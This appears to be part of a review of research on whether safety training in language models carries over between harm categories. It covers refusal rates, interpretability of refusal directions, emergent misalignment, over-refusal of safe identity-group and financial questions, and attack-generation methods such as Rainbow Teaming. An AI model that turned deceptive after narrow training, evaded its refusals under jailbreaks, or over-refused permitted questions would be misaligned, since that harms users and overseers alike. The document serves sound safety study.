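In the same experiment, safety training carried over much less from text requests to location requests than from one type of harm to another. The text refusals in training all concerned direct harm. The next table gives the refusal rates for harmful requests in each form.

| Refusals in training | Location: direct harm | Location: bias | Location: situational | Text: direct harm | Text: bias | Text: situational |
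|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 45.7% |
| Text only (20) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 88.3% | 63.4% |
| Location only (100) | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 84.8% |
| Both (120) | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 79.9% |

After training on text refusals, the model became more likely to supply a harmful location. The ordinary location tasks may explain this. The model was trained on 1,548 requests for a location and was supposed to fulfil all of them, so it could easily have learned to answer every such request.

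Training on location refusals carried over to text, but the model also refused 55.0% of the innocent requests that looked risky. This happened because its training no longer included harmless text questions for it to answer.

The text-only run had 20 refusals, compared with 100 in the location-only run. Shayegani and colleagues argue that the small number can't explain the failure, because the same 20 examples were enough to raise refusals in text. This is reasonable for direct harm and situational safety, but refusals of text requests about bias did not increase at all. A run with 100 text refusals would have settled whether the small number explains the failure.

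Larger commercial models have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 88.9% of bias requests in text but only 40.9% when the same requests asked for a location. Across the five models tested, the two refusal rates differed by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points, depending on the domain.

These results are relevant to text models as well, because harm category and form often go together in safety data. Requests about malware tend to ask for code, for example, while requests about hate speech tend to ask for jokes or essays. If a model's training data has few malware examples, it probably also has few refusals to write code. A researcher who removed the malware prompts and saw safety on malware drop sharply could conclude that training didn't transfer between harms, when in fact it didn't transfer between forms. To distinguish the two explanations, the remaining data would need to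 include refusals to write code for some other harmful purpose.

### Removing prompts that mention identity groups

Chehbouni and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that remove data from a set of preference pairs. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, older models chosen because they had little safety training of their own. They trained each model on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, on the full dataset, and on the filtered version without the 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, collecting 25 answers to each.

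| Model | Training data | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 49.18% | 23.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 1.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39.34% | 17.17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 0.98% | 0.13% |
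| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.54% | 25.95% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59.30% | 21.41% |

The filtered models kept between 80% and 95% of the increase in refusals of unsafe prompts. Most of what they kept probably came from direct training rather than transfer, because XSTest also covers violence, illegal activity and privacy, and the filtered data still included many prompts on those subjects. A score for unsafe discrimination prompts alone would be more informative.

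In GPT-2 Large, filtering reduced refusals of unsafe prompts by about 12 points and refusals of safe prompts by nearly 11. The gap between the two hardly changed, so the model had mostly become less likely to refuse either kind of prompt, without becoming much worse at telling them apart. The same was true of OPT, where the gap grew by about a point. In Pythia, the gap shrank by six points.

Filtering cut the training set by 4.2%, from 160,800 pairs to 154,076. It also shifted the mix toward shorter conversations. Judging from the average prompt lengths that Chehbouni and colleagues report, the removed prompts averaged about 265 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 150 for the rest. A long conversation is more likely to contain words like "old" or "young". Removing the same number of randomly chosen prompts of similar length would have shown how much of the change came from the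 identity terms.

The refusal counts are somewhat uncertain because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the models also used when they failed to understand a question. Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand when asked how to end a contract, whereas the filtered version gave an answer about notice periods. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Many of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF also fail to understand the question, so the models may have learned to sound confused as much as to refuse.

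The experiment is more convincing about over-refusal. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 terms into the same 25 safe prompts about identity groups. GPT-2 Large trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms that appeared more often in the helpful part of the dataset, such as "young", generally had lower refusal rates, and filtering reduced refusals for almost every term. Over-representing a topic among harmful requests can therefore make a model refuse harmless questions about it. Part of the reduction after filtering must come from the model refusing less in general, but that can't explain why one group's refusal rate was more than four times another's.

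### Small safety sets and unfamiliar harms

Researchers who build small safety datasets usually assume that variety helps. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 examples for models that reason before answering, started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources. Its developers sorted these into eight harm categories and filtered them in a way that preserved their variety, because earlier research had found that more diverse training helped models with unfamiliar tasks. That research is a sensible basis for the design, but it doesn't show how a model trained on these eight categories would do on a ninth.

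*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using safety examples that developers mix into later training so that a model keeps its refusals. When the sets were the same size, examples spread across harm categories worked slightly better than a random selection. Plain refusals were particularly effective. The study held out no category, so the benefit could come from transfer between categories or just from giving each category a few examples of its own.

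Preference training carried over poorly to one unfamiliar kind of harm. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests models on images and requests that show no obvious bad intent but are dangerous because of their likely consequences. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on two safety datasets. The model's score for recognising risks rose from 0.09 to 0.30 with 9,247 pairs from the first dataset, but only to 0.19 with 17,328 pairs from the second. They conclude that DPO mostly taught the model to react to toxic language. The datasets differ in many ways besides size, and the second one's larger size did not make up for those differences.

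Safety gains from removing dangerous knowledge seem to carry over between categories even less than gains from teaching refusals. *SoSBench* (2025) tested two open models after hazardous scientific knowledge had been removed from them. Overall safety improved slightly, mostly because the models had become worse at biology, and safety did not improve in other subjects. This is to be expected, since forgetting facts about pathogens would not train a model to decline questions about explosives.

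### Does harm spread in the same way?

Training can also make a model less safe, and here the evidence for broad effects is stronger. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the best-known result, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code when the user had not asked for it. The models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not do this. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

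An experiment at OpenAI is evidence against the explanation that the new training undoes the model's earlier safety training. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave the new training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Weakened refusals are a separate problem, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, but they can also spread between domains. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that two open models of about 7 billion parameters that lost their refusals in one domain also refused less in others. The effects were wider when the first domain was general safety than when it was cybersecurity.

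For the first small step of DPO, training towards safety carries over between harm categories exactly as much as training towards harm. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair turns one into the other. Since all the margins start at zero, the swap reverses the direction of each category's gradient but keeps its length. The transfer coefficient comes from the product of two gradients, so the two reversals cancel and the coefficient stays the same.

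Safety training may not spread across harm categories the way emergent misalignment does. Emergent misalignment usually starts from a well-behaved model and safety training from one that isn't, so the gradients are different. Most emergent misalignment experiments also train the model to imitate answers, without rejected answers to train against. Refusals use much the same words whatever the harm, while insecure code and malicious advice have almost no wording in common. If only wording mattered, refusals should spread more easily than harmful behavior. Harmful behavior spreads anyway, which suggests that models learn something more general than wording. One proposed explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* also describes, is that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable solution for the model than misbehaving only on the trained task. Researchers still disagree about this.

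There is also reason to expect safety to spread less easily than the loss of refusal, because a model must recognise an unfamiliar harm and act on it to refuse, but stops refusing if it loses only the second step. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) illustrates this with three models that write code. After harmful training, attacks on them succeeded at least 96.97% of the time, yet a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (AUC above 0.97). *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found both a general harm signal and signals for particular harms in three models of similar size. If this is true of models more generally, training on common harms may do little for a rare one that the general signal misses. The poor results for damage to robots and for harms hidden in consequences fit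 this account, but could have other explanations.

Researchers also judge the spread of misbehavior and the spread of safety by different standards. Most people would call the spread dramatic if narrow training made a model misbehave on 20% of unrelated questions, but they would probably call it weak if narrow safety training fixed 20% of a model's failures on other harms. A fair comparison would report the change in the harmful response rate for both.

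The spread of harm between categories still matters for imbalanced datasets, because many of their chosen answers are unsafe. If those answers are concentrated in a common category, training on that category could make the model worse at handling a rare one. Deleting badly labelled pairs from the common category might then help the rare category without adding any examples to it. It would be useful to know how many of the pairs Tran and colleagues deleted concerned harms other than adult content.

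## Evidence from inside models on whether refusal is shared across harms

Training a model on one harm often makes it safer on others, but behavioural tests cannot show why. If a single internal mechanism produces refusals for every harm, training on fraud examples should also strengthen refusals of malware requests. If each harm has its own mechanism, the model must learn to refuse a rare category from that category's few examples. Researchers have looked for these mechanisms inside open models, mostly ones with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

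### Finding a direction and testing it

Each layer of a model represents every token in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in space. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses, do the same for harmless prompts that it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

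A direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have nothing to do with how the model decides whether to refuse. Harmful prompts use different words, and activations reflect wording. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, directions for seven harm categories already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. These early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 on test prompts rewritten with different vocabulary. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish ten harm categories using a model's activations at the end of the prompt, with an average AUC of 0.937. The classifier already scored 0.903 at the first layer, so much of the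 information it used probably came from the words themselves.

Researchers therefore add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering, or remove the direction, and then check whether the model behaves differently. They use random directions as a control. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that, in the eight models it covers, adding the model's refusal direction raised refusals of unaltered prompts by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of the same length changed refusals by at most 2 points. Adding half as much of the refusal direction had a smaller effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, though other mechanisms in the model may also produce it.

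### From one refusal direction to several

In the best-known use of this method, described in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. But averaging over a mixture of harmful prompts always produces exactly one direction, whatever differences exist between harms, so this result does not by itself show that rare categories share a refusal mechanism with common ones. *Minionese* also describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that could each mediate refusal.

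Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harms such as hate speech and crime, as well as refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety-related ones were more alike. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, for example by adding professional disclaimers.

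The similarity under steering is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. In Gemma 2, steering along either the hate-speech or the crime direction made the model refuse all 200 test prompts, half of which were harmless. Steering that strong can hide any difference between harms. Removing directions was more informative. In Llama 3, removing the direction for one kind of refusal undid 14% to 39% of the refusals in a mixed test pool, while removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds undid about 70%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core but also have distinct parts. They estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each type, so noise could account for some of the apparent differences.

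Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether refusal has a common core. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features drawn from thousands, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that contributed to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately for seven harm categories. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Suppressing these shared features weakened refusal in all seven categories, and weakened it more than suppressing the features specific to the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect.

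Yeo and colleagues also found that features for harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, came before the refusal features and activated them. Turning down the harm features suppressed the refusal features by about half in both models, while turning down random features suppressed them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

Their choice of categories limits what this means for rare harms. They started with the eleven categories of CatQA, a set of harmful questions, and kept the seven in which the models refused more than 80% of requests. A separate weakness would have been easiest to find in the four they left out.

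### Recognising harm and refusing it

To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise the harm and then decline to answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent these two steps separately. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the model's answer, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

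*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes an experiment meant to show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different jobs. The researchers gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In a discussion of the paper, the researchers explained that they had wanted a task in which the two directions would lead to opposite answers. But "No" is also a way of refusing, so the unchanged answer might reflect a push towards negative words and not a judgement that the request was safe. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem.

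The same researchers found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. A detector based on Qwen2's harm signal was 75% accurate on prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers, compared with 17.8% for the safety judge Llama Guard 3.

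Recognition and refusal also seem to arise at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked both across the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The model's representation of moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training shifted it once without rebuilding it. But the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Safety training may therefore mostly need to connect a model's existing knowledge of rare harms to refusal, rather than teach it much about what makes them wrong.

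Refusal can depend only partly on a model's representation of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs and measured how much of the effect on refusal carried over. About three quarters of the effect came from outside the representation of moral content, and refusal depended mainly on a simpler harm signal. A model might therefore correctly judge an action wrong when asked, yet still help with it. The swapping experiment covered only OLMo, and in Llama 3.1 8B refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

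### Removing parameters linked to one harm

Another approach is to change the model's parameters instead of its activations. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether models use the same parameters to produce different kinds of harmful answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded parameters that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and removed those of the rest that contributed most to harmful answers. They removed at most about 0.001% of a model's parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

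The tests covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. For each pair of categories, the researchers used examples from one to identify parameters and measured harmful answers in the other. They first removed examples that belonged to both. A request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, could not be used to identify malware parameters if privacy was the test category. They filtered the test requests too, and ran a comparison only if at least 50 examples remained to identify the parameters.

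Transfer was strong for almost every pair. Removing parameters identified from malware, for example, substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The parameters for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, while those for harmful answers and trivia questions barely overlapped. Removing random parameters of similar size had essentially no effect.

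Orgad and colleagues also removed parameters identified from all harms together. They tested the models under attacks that bypassed refusal, so that extra refusals could not explain the results. On requests from the dataset used to find the parameters, harmfulness scores fell by 82% to 95%, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. In a harder test on a separate set of requests, Llama's score under the strongest attack fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46. Removing the parameters greatly reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the study was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, but the later wording, "shared across harm types", describes these results better.

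The study is about producing harmful answers, which is different from refusing to give them. Orgad and colleagues found largely separate parameters for generating harmful answers, refusing requests, detecting harm and explaining it, with overlaps below 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. After they removed the parameters for harmful answers, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. A model could therefore have one shared mechanism for writing harmful text and still recognise each harm separately.

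Shared parameters for harmful answers could still help rare categories during preference training. If harmful answers about fraud and malware depend on some of the same parameters, using DPO to make rejected answers about fraud less likely should tend to make harmful answers about malware less likely too. This is an inference, since Orgad and colleagues did not train models on preference pairs from single categories.

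Orgad and colleagues examined OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training. When refusal was bypassed, removing parameters reduced harmful answers by only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, but by 94.1% after DPO. (Both figures allow a loss of up to ten points in trivia accuracy.) Preference training may therefore gather the ability to produce harmful answers into fewer, more separable parameters, though they say that establishing the cause would take a more controlled experiment. The separation was also clearer in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

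The removal had side effects on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Shared parameters can evidently spread refusal to harmless questions on neighbouring topics.

### What remains of a category's harm signal

Different harms could have much in common inside a model and still differ in ways that affect safety. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, such as employment scams and racial hate. In nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the classifiers' directions. But when the researchers removed each classifier's direction from the activations and trained a new classifier, it was also highly accurate. They used only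 ten prompts per subcategory, and because they compared these with ordinary instructions from another dataset, some of the shared direction may just distinguish one dataset from the other.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* uses more closely matched prompts. One pair, for instance, asks for a plan to grow either cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. The researchers built 100 such pairs for each of CatQA's eleven categories, plus a mixed set, and studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then calculated what they call a category residual:

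$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Here *v_c* is the harm direction for category *c*, and *v̂_g* is the general harm direction from the mixed set, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of *v_c* that lies along *v̂_g*. If *v_c* has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the general direction, the residual has length 0.6. The residual could represent only the topic, such as drugs or elections, or it could also carry information about harm.

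The researchers added each residual to the activations for harmless requests and asked the models whether those requests could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

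Residuals could also make models refuse harmless requests, but this effect was less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. Within a single model, a larger increase in harmful judgements did not always bring more refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse 1.0% of requests. The illegal-activity residual raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1%.

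Most residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers more than random directions did. A residual contains none of the general signal in the layer where the researchers add it, but each layer transforms what it receives, so a later layer can turn a sign of a specific harm, such as racial hatred, into a sign of general harm.

These results are consistent with the harmful response rates that Kumar and colleagues measured after DPO. Among the named categories, their models did worst in political campaigning, unqualified professional advice, fraud, economic harm and malware. The five categories whose residuals had little or no effect are the same, except that CatQA has financial advice instead of professional advice. The two rare categories in which their models did best, adult content and child sexual abuse, correspond to categories whose residuals carried information about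 harm.

If someone picked five of the eleven categories at random, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 462. But the comparison is only suggestive, because nobody predicted the match in advance and the two studies have only Llama 3 8B in common. A simpler explanation is that requests about fraud, finance or campaigning often resemble ordinary office work, which could both weaken the residuals and make the requests harder to refuse. Even so, a category with no harm signal of its own would depend entirely on the general signal, and this dependence could matter most when the category has few training examples.

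### Shared refusal behind separate recognition

The evidence for shared refusal is compatible with the evidence for category-specific harm signals. When someone asks for ransomware, features specific to malware may respond first and strengthen a general harm signal, which then triggers the same refusal mechanism that handles threats or drug dealing. Training on common harms would improve that mechanism for every category, but a rare harm that the model failed to recognise would not trigger it.

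A developer whose model is weak on one category of harm would want to know whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it but fails to refuse. If the harm signal is faint on the requests that the model wrongly answers, the model probably needs examples that teach it to recognise that harm, including harmless requests that look similar. If the signal is strong on those requests, more data about the topic may be less useful than training that ties recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions, and reports that it improved safety without reducing general ability.

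Researchers have mostly studied harm recognition where it already works. The residual study used only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, and Yeo and colleagues similarly kept only well-refused categories. The harm signals in failed cases could look quite different. Both studies and Shah and colleagues' work also take their categories from CatQA, so all three could share any quirks in how it divides harms.

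Most of these studies examine finished models, but Maruyama and Pace followed seven harm categories through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They found that the relations between the categories' directions had largely settled early in pretraining. Privacy remained the furthest from general harm, although it moved somewhat closer during supervised fine-tuning. The study covers only one model trained on one mix of data, so it can't show whether more privacy examples would have strengthened the harm signal for privacy requests.

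## Trials of targeted data collection

A developer whose model handles malware requests badly can collect more examples about malware. The effect of such targeted data collection is hard to test because the new examples usually differ from the old ones in more than topic. They may also be more numerous, better written or harder, and any of these differences could make the model safer. To isolate the effect of category coverage, a trial must train two models on the same number of examples from the same source and vary only how those examples are distributed across types of harm.

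### The same number of examples, spread evenly

The simplest method is a quota, in which developers sort a pool of prompts by harm category and take an equal number from each. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), for example, describes a training set with four prompts from each of 45 categories in SORRY-Bench and 20 from each of 11 in HEx-PHI. Combining equal quotas from two taxonomies doesn't give equal coverage, because a harm with a category in both would get 24 prompts, while one listed only in SORRY-Bench would get four.

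The trial in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* comes closest to isolating the effect of category coverage. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 2,483 that an earlier team had made by rewriting prompts from Anthropic's red-team set and generating safe answers. A language model labelled the examples by harm category. The researchers compared choosing examples at random with choosing equal numbers from each category. In another version, they chose equally from each category but used only refusals of harmful instructions, leaving out the pool's harmless prompts and the safe answers that weren't refusals.

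The table shows how often the models answered attack prompts from SALAD-Bench unsafely. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random draw | Even across categories | Even across categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
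| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Spreading the examples evenly helped by four percentage points at 150 examples and by less than two at every other size, with no gain at 350. The error ranges for the even and random draws overlap throughout, so the benefit of coverage alone is probably real but small. Adding more examples had a much larger effect.

It makes sense that the benefit would fade as the sets grow. Suppose a category has 25 examples in the pool, or about 1%. A random draw of 150 would miss it about one time in five, whereas a draw split evenly across 14 categories would include about 11 of its examples. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten anyway. An even draw of that size would need about 71 examples from each category, more than the 25 available.

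Sampling only refusals lowered the unsafe rate at every size, and at five of the seven sizes the reduction was larger than from spreading the examples evenly. Four other models also became safer with evenly spread refusals than with random examples, but the two sets differed in both coverage and type of answer, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Over-refusal on XSTest rose as the researchers added more safety examples, while the safety gains shrank. They did not report safety by category, so the small benefit of even coverage may not have gone to the rare categories. They also trained their models to imitate answers, and training on preference pairs could give different results.

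### Balancing by discarding data

A developer with enough data can even out the categories by discarding some of it. *DT-Guard* is a large-scale example, though it trains a safety classifier, not a chat model. Its developers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, started with 1,918,565 samples from many public sources. A language model gave each sample a risk type and a safety label. When the model's safety label disagreed with the original, the model judged the sample three more times. Human experts checked any unanimous correction, and samples with split votes went into a "borderline" class.

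This quality check left 1,121,574 samples. Balancing then cut the set by 28%, to 811,897. The developers adjusted both the ratio of safe to unsafe samples and the mix of risk types. The final set has exactly 450,000 safe samples, which suggests a cap on that class, so many of the discarded samples may have been safe ones unrelated to any of the nine risk types.

The developers did not test balancing on its own. Their experiments varied the labels for users' intent, the amount of written reasoning in the training data, extra training on hard cases, and a final round of DPO. Together these changes raised the average F1 score from 0.851 to 0.878. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) On XSTest, F1 rose from 0.871 to 0.929, but the score mixes missed harms with false alarms, so it doesn't measure over-refusal directly.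 The developers reported no scores by risk type. They could have measured the effect of balancing by training a second classifier on 811,897 samples drawn at random from the same 1,121,574.

Discarding common examples may not help rare categories much. In a single pass over the data, the model trains on the same rare examples whether or not the developer discards common ones. If training on common harms also improves how the model handles rare ones, discarding common examples removes some of that benefit. The rare category should gain mainly if the common examples were making the model worse at it, or if the developer uses the saved computing time for more passes. Balancing may also keep a classifier from learning to label ambiguous texts as a common risk type.

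### Searching real traffic for rare harms

Discarding is of little use when a category has hardly any examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI faced this problem when it built the classifier behind its moderation service. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so someone reading prompts at random would have to go through about 2,500 to find one.

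They therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random batch of user traffic. People then labelled some texts picked at random, some that the classifier rated as probably harmful in a particular category, and some with a score near 0.5, where it was least certain. These texts went into the training set, and the cycle repeated.

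To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, adding about 2,000 texts in each. They compared the results with three rounds of random selection. In a separate experiment, they trained classifiers on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 synthetic texts, and finally 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic. The table shows the share of selected texts in each category for the first experiment and the classifiers' AUPRC scores for the second. AUPRC runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier finds most texts in a category while flagging few others.

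| Category | Random picks | Active-learning picks | Score: public texts | Score: plus synthetic | Score: plus real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
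| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many examples as random selection in every category. At these rates, three rounds would produce about 110 texts about self-harm, compared with about five from random selection. Active learning also improved the classifier more in all eight categories, but the improvements for the rarest harms are uncertain. If the 5,500 test texts had the same mix as the randomly selected texts, only about five concerned self-harm and one or two contained hateful threats.

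Active learning found more examples of every category, raising the share of picks with any harmful label from 3.4% to about 40%, but it did little to even out the categories. Sexual content was about 50 times as common as hateful threats among the random picks and 38 times as common among the active-learning picks. The ratio of sexual content to sexual content involving minors rose from about 6 to more than 10. The trial is therefore much better evidence for the value of having more harmful examples than for the value of balance.

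In the second experiment, Markov and colleagues used synthetic texts partly to reduce false alarms. An earlier version of the classifier had confidently rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. This reduced but did not eliminate the bias, and it improved the score for hateful content. The synthetic texts barely helped with self-harm, where the large gain came from adding real traffic. But the real texts came from the same traffic as the test data, so quantity, coverage and similarity to the test all changed together.

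For harms that were still scarce after several rounds of active learning, synthetic texts written by GPT-3 improved the classifier when people labelled and inspected them. Adding a batch of unchecked synthetic texts twice the size of the labelled set made the classifier worse.

Self-harm is so rare in ordinary traffic that even a low false-alarm rate matters. If 0.04% of prompts concern self-harm and a model wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 25 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI has described the same difficulty with ChatGPT, which has to distinguish a small number of risky conversations from hundreds of millions of safe ones a day.

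### Filling a grid of harms and attack styles

Another method uses language models to write the attacks. Without constraints, the models tend to repeat attacks that have already worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, such as a request about fraud written with misspellings.

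At each step, the program picks a random prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the model under attack answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers.

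The search worked less well when it improved each cell separately, without borrowing prompts from other cells. This suggests that an attack designed for one harm can be a good starting point for another. Removing the similarity check raised the success rate to 99%, but the search then reused effective prompts in many cells. A grid with a prompt under every label therefore may not cover a hundred different situations.

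Samvelyan and colleagues then used the method to fill 15 grids and trained Llama 2-chat 7B on refusals of the 1,200 prompts in 12 of them, with 120 prompts for each risk category. Attack success on the 300 prompts in the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%, but these prompts had the same categories and styles as the training prompts, and the search had optimised them against the model before training. When the researchers ran the search again on the trained model, attack success reached 39%, which is a better guide to how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

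The trained model's helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers did not test over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the model may have become too cautious without their noticing. They also did not train a comparison model on 1,200 attacks collected without a grid, and they reported only the average effect of training. The result shows that training on these attacks helps against similar attacks, but not that even coverage was the reason.

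Later methods extend the idea. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that training a single attacker model limits coverage, and searches for attacks that are varied and effective across risks and styles. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a grid of 10 risks by 12 styles to collect 800 prompts for reinforcement learning.

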